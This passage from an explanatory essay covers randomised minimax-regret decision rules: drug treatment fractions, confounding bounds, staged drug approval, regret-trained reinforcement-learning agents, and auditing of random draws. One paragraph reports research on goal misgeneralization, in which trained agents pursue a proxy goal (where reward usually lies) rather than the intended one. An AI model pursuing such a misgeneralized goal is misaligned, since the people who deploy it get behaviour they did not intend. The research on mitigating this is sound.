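Engelen and colleagues built sets of policies, which they call adaptive policy portfolios, for problems with two uncertain parameters. They divided the possible parameter values into 100 cells and found the best policy for the middle of each cell. They estimated each policy's regret in every cell, grouped policies with similar regrets, and kept one from each group. They estimated the portfolio's largest regret from 1,000 random parameter values, repeating the test with three samples.

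| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, medium-sized drone problem | Regret, data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

A second policy removes about 79 per cent of the estimated regret in the drone problem and 73 per cent in the data centre. These percentages may overstate the loss from using the best single policy, because the policy in the first row was chosen by the grouping method rather than by minimising maximum regret. Random samples may also miss the worst parameter values. The data centre's highest possible value is 2,080, so even a regret of 14.28 is less than 1 per cent of it.

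The table assumes that someone always picks the best policy in the portfolio for the true parameters. Engelen and colleagues separately tested whether a controller could learn during use which policy was best. The controller treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and tried one policy for 100 steps in each round. After 10,000 rounds in the data-centre problem, it had identified the best policy in about half of the runs with ten policies. The policy it recommended was by then almost as good as the best, but 10,000 rounds is a million steps. A system that runs continuously may have time for this much learning, but there is no time for it in a one-off decision such as a café owner's order for a single repair.

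If nothing reveals the fault before the café owner orders, having both repairs available does not help her, and only a toss can lower her largest regret. An imperfect test can remove most of the need for a toss. Suppose her free test indicates the wrong fault with probability e instead of 0.1, where e is at most 1/2. Following the test without further randomising gives a largest regret of 6e, while the best randomised rule gives 12e/(2 + e).

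| Probability that the test is wrong | Largest regret from following the test | Largest regret with the best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.40 |

Forbidding her to toss a coin now raises her largest regret by at most a quarter. In the last row, the test carries no information about the fault, yet following it is better than always ordering a, because the test's errors randomise her choice as a fair coin would.

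## Treatment rules, trained agents and practical use, 2007 to 2026

Economists have worked out randomised minimax-regret rules most fully for treatment choice, in which a planner decides who receives a new drug, a training course or some other intervention. Unlike someone deciding a single case, the planner usually decides for many people at once and can treat some of them and not others.

### The treated fraction

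Suppose a health service can give a new drug to 10,000 similar patients. The drug changes the share who recover by an amount τ. The service knows only that τ lies between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. If it treats a fraction z of the patients, its regret per patient is (1 − z)τ when τ is positive and z|τ| when τ is negative. The largest regret is therefore the larger of (1 − z)U and z|L|. As with the café owner's two repairs, it is smallest when these are equal:

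z = U/(U + |L|) = U/(U − L), with a largest regret of U|L|/(U + |L|).

If the drug might raise the recovery rate by up to 40 percentage points or lower it by up to 10, the service should treat 80 per cent of the patients. Its largest possible regret is then 8 percentage points, or 800 recoveries, compared with 1,000 recoveries if it treats everyone and 4,000 if it treats no one.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), credit this solution to a 2007 paper by the economist Charles Manski and note that no other fraction does as well. Manski had proved a more general result in a working paper, *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005). He showed that when either of two treatments might be better, the minimax-regret rule almost always gives each to part of the population,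 whatever the reason for the planner's incomplete knowledge.

### Splitting a population and tossing one coin

The service can apply the 80 per cent figure by drawing separately for each patient or by making one draw that decides for all 10,000.

| Method | Recoveries lost if the drug adds 40 points | Recoveries lost if the drug costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each patient | Almost always 760 to 840 | Almost always 790 to 810 |
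| One draw for everyone | 0 with probability 0.8, 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 1,000 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.2 |

The expected loss is 800 in every cell. If the service makes a separate draw for each patient, the realised loss is close to 800, and the service can remove the remaining variation by picking exactly 8,000 patients at random. The averaging depends only on the draws being separate, so it works even though the drug either works for all the patients or harms them all.

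A decision about a single irreversible case resembles the second row. If the drug works but the patient doesn't receive it because of the random draw, their chance of recovery is 40 percentage points lower than it could have been, and later draws can't make up for this.

Manski illustrates the value of splitting with an invented disease, x-pox. Only one of two treatments works, and everyone who does not receive it dies. Under minimax regret, each treatment goes to half the population, so half survive for certain. Choosing one treatment for everyone by a coin toss gives the same expected number of survivors, but either everybody survives or nobody does.

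Even a Bayesian, who has no reason to randomise, may want to split a population between treatments. Suppose she believes that treatment b works with probability 0.7. If social welfare is proportional to the survival rate, she gives b to everyone. If welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate, so that losing everyone is infinitely bad, she gives b to 70 per cent. Manski points out that such a rule is not a mixed strategy, because the fractions are fixed and chance only determines who falls into which group. People choosing for themselves would not produce this split, because they would all take b.

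The treated-fraction formula assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that most work in this field makes the same assumption. The assumption fails for a vaccine, because vaccinating half the population gives the other half some protection.

### When the data make a draw unnecessary

Suppose the health service runs a trial that estimates τ without bias, with a standard error of σ, and then treats everyone if the estimate is positive and no one otherwise. The expected regret of this rule is largest, at about 0.17σ, when the true effect is about 0.75σ. If the effect is much smaller, the estimate often has the wrong sign but the resulting mistake does little harm, and if it is much larger, mistakes are rare. Sampling error already makes the decision vary, so randomising it further does not reduce the maximum regret. Stoye and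 others have shown that in some problems of this kind the minimax-regret rule is essentially unique and does not randomise.

A trial may not determine the sign of a treatment's effect, no matter how many people take part. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, studied samples with missing outcomes and found that a planner attains minimax regret by randomising over two rules.

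Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that has to rely on a trial from another country. The effect at home may differ from the effect abroad by up to k in either direction. If the effect abroad is m, the effect at home may be as high as m + k. A government that adopts the policy only when the estimate is positive fails to adopt it with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its expected regret can therefore be as high as

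(m + k)·Φ(−m/σ).

At m = 0 this equals k/2. No rule can guarantee less, because if the effect abroad is zero and the effect at home is equally likely to be k or −k, the foreign estimate provides no information about which it is.

At m = 0 the slope of the expression is 1/2 − 0.4k/σ, which is negative if k is greater than about 1.25σ. The expression then exceeds k/2 when m is slightly below zero. The government is reacting too sharply to small negative estimates, and it can bring its largest regret down to k/2 by letting the treated fraction rise gradually with the estimate. If k is less than about 1.25σ, the only optimal rule adopts the policy for everyone or for no one, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the available estimates.

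In a numerical example that Montiel Olea and colleagues base on earlier empirical work, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9. Adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive has a maximum regret of about 12.5, compared with 9.4 for the best randomised rules. One of these rules approximately puts the estimate Y into the treated-fraction formula, treating a fraction (Y + 18.75)/37.5 when Y is between −18.75 and 18.75, no one below that range and everyone above it.

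This example has infinitely many optimal rules, and they can lead to different actions for the same data. With an estimate of 20, the rule just described treats everyone, while another optimal rule treats 92 per cent. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the rule that randomises for the narrowest range of estimates, because policy makers may be reluctant to expose only part of a population to a new policy. They acknowledge that having several optimal rules can make a decision harder to explain.

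Their proof that randomising is necessary covers only rules that depend on the data through one weighted sum of the estimates. A more complicated rule could use an irrelevant part of the data, such as the last digit of an estimate, as a source of randomness. It would look deterministic but would hedge in the same way as a randomised rule.

Minimising the average squared regret gives a further reason to split a population. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) derives rules under this criterion in which the treated fraction depends on the estimated effect divided by its standard error. In one example, the rule treats 54 per cent of the population, or 46 per cent if a single outcome in the data changes. A rule that treats everyone or no one can switch from treating everyone to treating no one after such a change. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*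 (2023), the optimal rule under this criterion treats only a fraction of the population, however narrow the range of possible effects.

This argument applies only if some people are treated and others are not. If a single toss decides for everyone, the regret is either zero or the full effect. The expected squared regret is then linear in the probability of treating, so an intermediate probability has no special advantage when the effect is known.

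### Unobserved confounding

Planners often have records of past treatment instead of a trial. Patients who chose a drug may have been healthier or more motivated than those who did not, in ways that nobody recorded. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, limit this bias by assuming that unrecorded factors multiply or divide a person's odds of having received the treatment by at most a number Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden bias.

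Suppose half of a group took the drug, and 60 per cent of them recovered, compared with 50 per cent of the others. With Λ = 1, the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points and everyone should have it. With Λ = 1.5, the planner has to allow for what might have happened if each half had done the opposite.

1. Among those who did not take the drug, the shares who would have recovered and not recovered with it can each differ from the 60 and 40 per cent among the takers by a factor of at most 1.5. Their recovery rate with the drug is therefore between 40 and 73 per cent.
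2. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate of the takers without the drug is between 33 and 67 per cent.
3. Averaging over the two halves, between 50 and 67 per cent of the whole group would recover if everyone took the drug, and between 42 and 58 per cent if no one did.
4. The effect of the drug is therefore between −8.3 and 25 points.

Jin and colleagues prove that the minimax-regret rule applies the treated-fraction formula separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics. The rule treats everyone in a group if all the possible effects are positive, and no one if all are negative. It randomises only when the possible effects include both positive and negative values. In this example, it treats 75 per cent of the group, and the largest regret is 6.25 points.

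Other criteria handle an undetermined sign without randomising.

| Criterion | Choice when the effect may have either sign | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Treat the fraction U/(U − L) | Treat 75 per cent |
| Minimax regret without randomising | Treat everyone if U is larger than −L, otherwise no one | Treat everyone |
| Maximin value | Choose the option with the higher guaranteed outcome | Treat everyone, since 50 per cent is more than 42 |
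| Largest guaranteed improvement on current policy | Keep the current policy | Change nothing |

The rule in the second row treats everyone if the midpoint of the range is above zero. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a midpoint rule of this type for outcomes in ordered categories, such as worse, unchanged and better. When the range includes both positive and negative effects, a fractional rule would have a lower maximum expected regret.

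A planner can also let people choose for themselves, since their choices may reflect things the planner does not know. Jin and colleagues added this option in an analysis of an American job-training programme, using maximin value. The rule they estimated required 93.5 per cent of applicants to train with Λ = 1, and left the choice to 98.5 per cent with Λ = 1.5.

### Learning from a split

Treating only some people also helps a planner learn whether the treatment works. Suppose the health service treats 8,000 patients and leaves 2,000 untreated, and about half of each group recovers. The standard error of the difference between the two recovery rates is then about 1.25 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 40 points from a loss of 10. If recovery is quick, the service can use the result to decide whether to treat all or none of the next 10,000 patients, with little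 risk of error. The comparison is reliable only if the service chose at random which patients to treat.

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, applies this idea to successive groups of patients. As the evidence improves, the planner recalculates the fraction of each new group that receives the drug. If early results narrow the possible effects from between −10 and 40 points to between −4 and 36, the fraction rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Once the lower end of the range is above zero, every new patient receives the drug. The planner chooses each fraction to limit regret in the current group, and any evidence this produces for later groups is a by-product.

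Manski proposes that drug regulators work in a similar way. During a long trial, a regulator would allow limited sales of the new drug, raise the limit as the evidence grew stronger, and make a final decision when the trial had produced enough evidence. In a revised version of the paper, Manski argues that this would encourage better studies and reduce the harm from mistaken approvals and rejections, and he outlines a form of the proposal that the US Food and Drug Administration could adopt.

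A cap on sales would not by itself reproduce the minimax-regret rule. If doctors or patients decide who gets the limited supply, the treated patients may differ from the rest, and the confounding problem returns. A random draw among eligible patients would avoid this.

### Trained agents

In reinforcement learning, researchers train software agents by trial and error, usually in simulation. When they cannot specify the environment an agent will operate in, they can treat the possible environments as scenarios and train the agent to keep its largest regret across them small.

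In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called PAIRED. It trains three neural networks together. One designs environments, such as mazes, and the other two are agents that try to solve them. The designer's reward is the amount by which the second agent outscores the first. This gap serves as an estimate of the first agent's regret, which can't be calculated exactly because the best possible score is unknown. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and the second agent jointly do the best they can against the first, the first agent's policy minimises the largest regret. But training may not reach such an equilibrium, and a weak second agent makes the regret look smaller than it is.

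Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, search for the least favourable prior as well as the policy. For a finite list of decision processes, they start with all possible priors and repeatedly test one near the centre of those that remain. They find the best policy for that prior and compute its regret in each process. They use these regrets to rule out priors that cannot be least favourable. With high probability, each test removes at least a third of the remaining set.

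In an example with two processes, the minimax policy is a mixture of two best replies to the least favourable prior, as the theory predicts. In tests with 16 processes, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior.

For an infinite set of processes, Kleine Buening and colleagues adjust the prior and the policy in small alternating steps. In their experiment, the processes have five states and two actions and run for 1,000 periods. The resulting policy depends on the history and gives every action a positive probability. It was the most robust of the three policies they compared across six priors, but the method is not guaranteed to find a minimax policy when the set is infinite. Even for a finite set, it is guaranteed only to come close to a point where small changes bring little further improvement.

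Both methods allow randomised policies, since the agents' networks assign probabilities to actions. The regret results apply to an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities. If an operator makes the agent always take its most likely action, the agent follows a different policy, whose regret may be much higher, as it was for the market stall owner. The operator would have to compute or estimate that policy's regret separately.

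*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), studies agents that learn the wrong goal, such as going to the place where the reward usually lies instead of to the reward itself. If few training environments reveal the difference, such an agent can have a nearly optimal average score, but its maximum regret cannot be close to the minimum achievable because its regret is high in environments where the two goals conflict. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust to this problem than training on random environments, although it did not always find a minimax-regret policy. The benefit comes from the minimax-regret criterion and does not depend on randomising actions.

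### Existing practice and proposals

Organisations already randomise decisions, but mostly for reasons other than minimising maximum regret. Medical researchers assign treatments at random in clinical trials to learn which works better. The job-training study that Jin and colleagues reanalysed randomised eligibility for training, which helps researchers separate the effect of training from the motivation of those who sign up. Guards vary their routes so that burglars cannot predict them.

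Minimax-regret treatment rules are at an earlier stage. Manski's plan for drug approval is only a proposal. Jin and colleagues apply their maximin rules to past data on job training and on Head Start, an American preschool programme, but present their minimax-regret rule only as a theorem. The trained agents were tested in simulations. The evidence that these rules would work in an organisation is therefore indirect.

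### Explaining a draw and treating like cases alike

The treated-fraction rule is simple to explain to practitioners, which answers Grand-Clément's worry about random choices in this case. A doctor can check that treating 80 per cent of patients risks losing 8 recoveries per 100 whether the drug works or harms, and that treating everyone or no one risks losing more. It is harder to answer a patient who asks why she did not receive the drug when someone with the same condition did. The only answer is that the evidence did not show which choice was better and that the random draw did not select her for treatment.

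That answer may conflict with the principle of "equal treatment of equals", which Manski identifies as a possible legal or ethical obstacle. However, the draw gives similar patients the same chance of receiving each treatment, so they are treated unequally only after it. The same defence applies to lotteries for scarce goods, but it is arguably stronger here because nobody knows at the time of the draw whether the patients who receive the drug will do better, whereas the winners of a housing lottery know that they have gained. The defence weakens once later evidence shows which treatment is better, and the organisation should then stop randomising.

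Manski also suggests that treating a fraction of people has a political advantage, because it leaves room for compromise in a legislature that might otherwise divide over treating everyone or no one. But the compromise may not be the fraction that minimises the largest regret. If the legislators settle on 50 per cent when the formula gives 80, the largest regret rises from 8 points to 20.

### Approval, testing and records

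*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* argues that planning in advance suits medical decisions because regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it. Regulators can examine a randomised policy because its probabilities can be written down in full, and if the list of scenarios is short, they can compute the expected regret in each. They also have to judge every action the policy might take, since each patient receives one treatment and not an average of several. A policy should not give even a small probability to an action that would be unacceptable on its own.

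Randomising makes testing slower. A tester needs about 1,500 draws to confirm, to within 2 percentage points, that a system chooses an action 80 per cent of the time. If an action has a probability of 1 per cent in some state, the tester needs about 300 visits to that state to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. It is often easier to inspect the stated probabilities, test the random number generator separately and force the system to take each action in turn.

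If the horizon is finite, another solution is to randomise only at the start, by drawing one complete deterministic policy from an equivalent lottery. The organisation then runs that policy, which always responds to the same history in the same way. Testers can examine every policy in the lottery beforehand, since an optimal lottery needs no more policies than there are scenarios. An organisation with many cases needs a separate lottery for each to keep the averaging that comes from splitting cases between policies.

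A record of each draw lets an auditor check that staff followed the result and did not keep drawing until they got one they liked. The record should include the probabilities, the random number and the action taken. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who has the seed can reproduce the sequence. Anyone else with it can predict the next draw, so where somebody could exploit this, the organisation has to keep the seed secret until it has acted.

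The draw also has to be independent of the scenario and of the people it affects. Suppose a clinic gives the drug only to patients who arrive from Monday to Thursday. If equal numbers arrive each weekday, it treats 80 per cent of patients. But Friday's patients may be sicker, and a doctor who knows the timetable can send a favoured patient on a day when the clinic gives the drug. A random number generator avoids both problems and costs almost nothing.

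Even with a well-made draw, a clinic can treat too many patients if those who do not receive the drug can return and try again. A second draw the next day raises a patient's overall chance of receiving the drug from 80 per cent to 96 per cent. If the drug is harmful, the largest regret then rises from 8 points to 9.6. The clinic can prevent this by making one draw for each patient and keeping the result on file.
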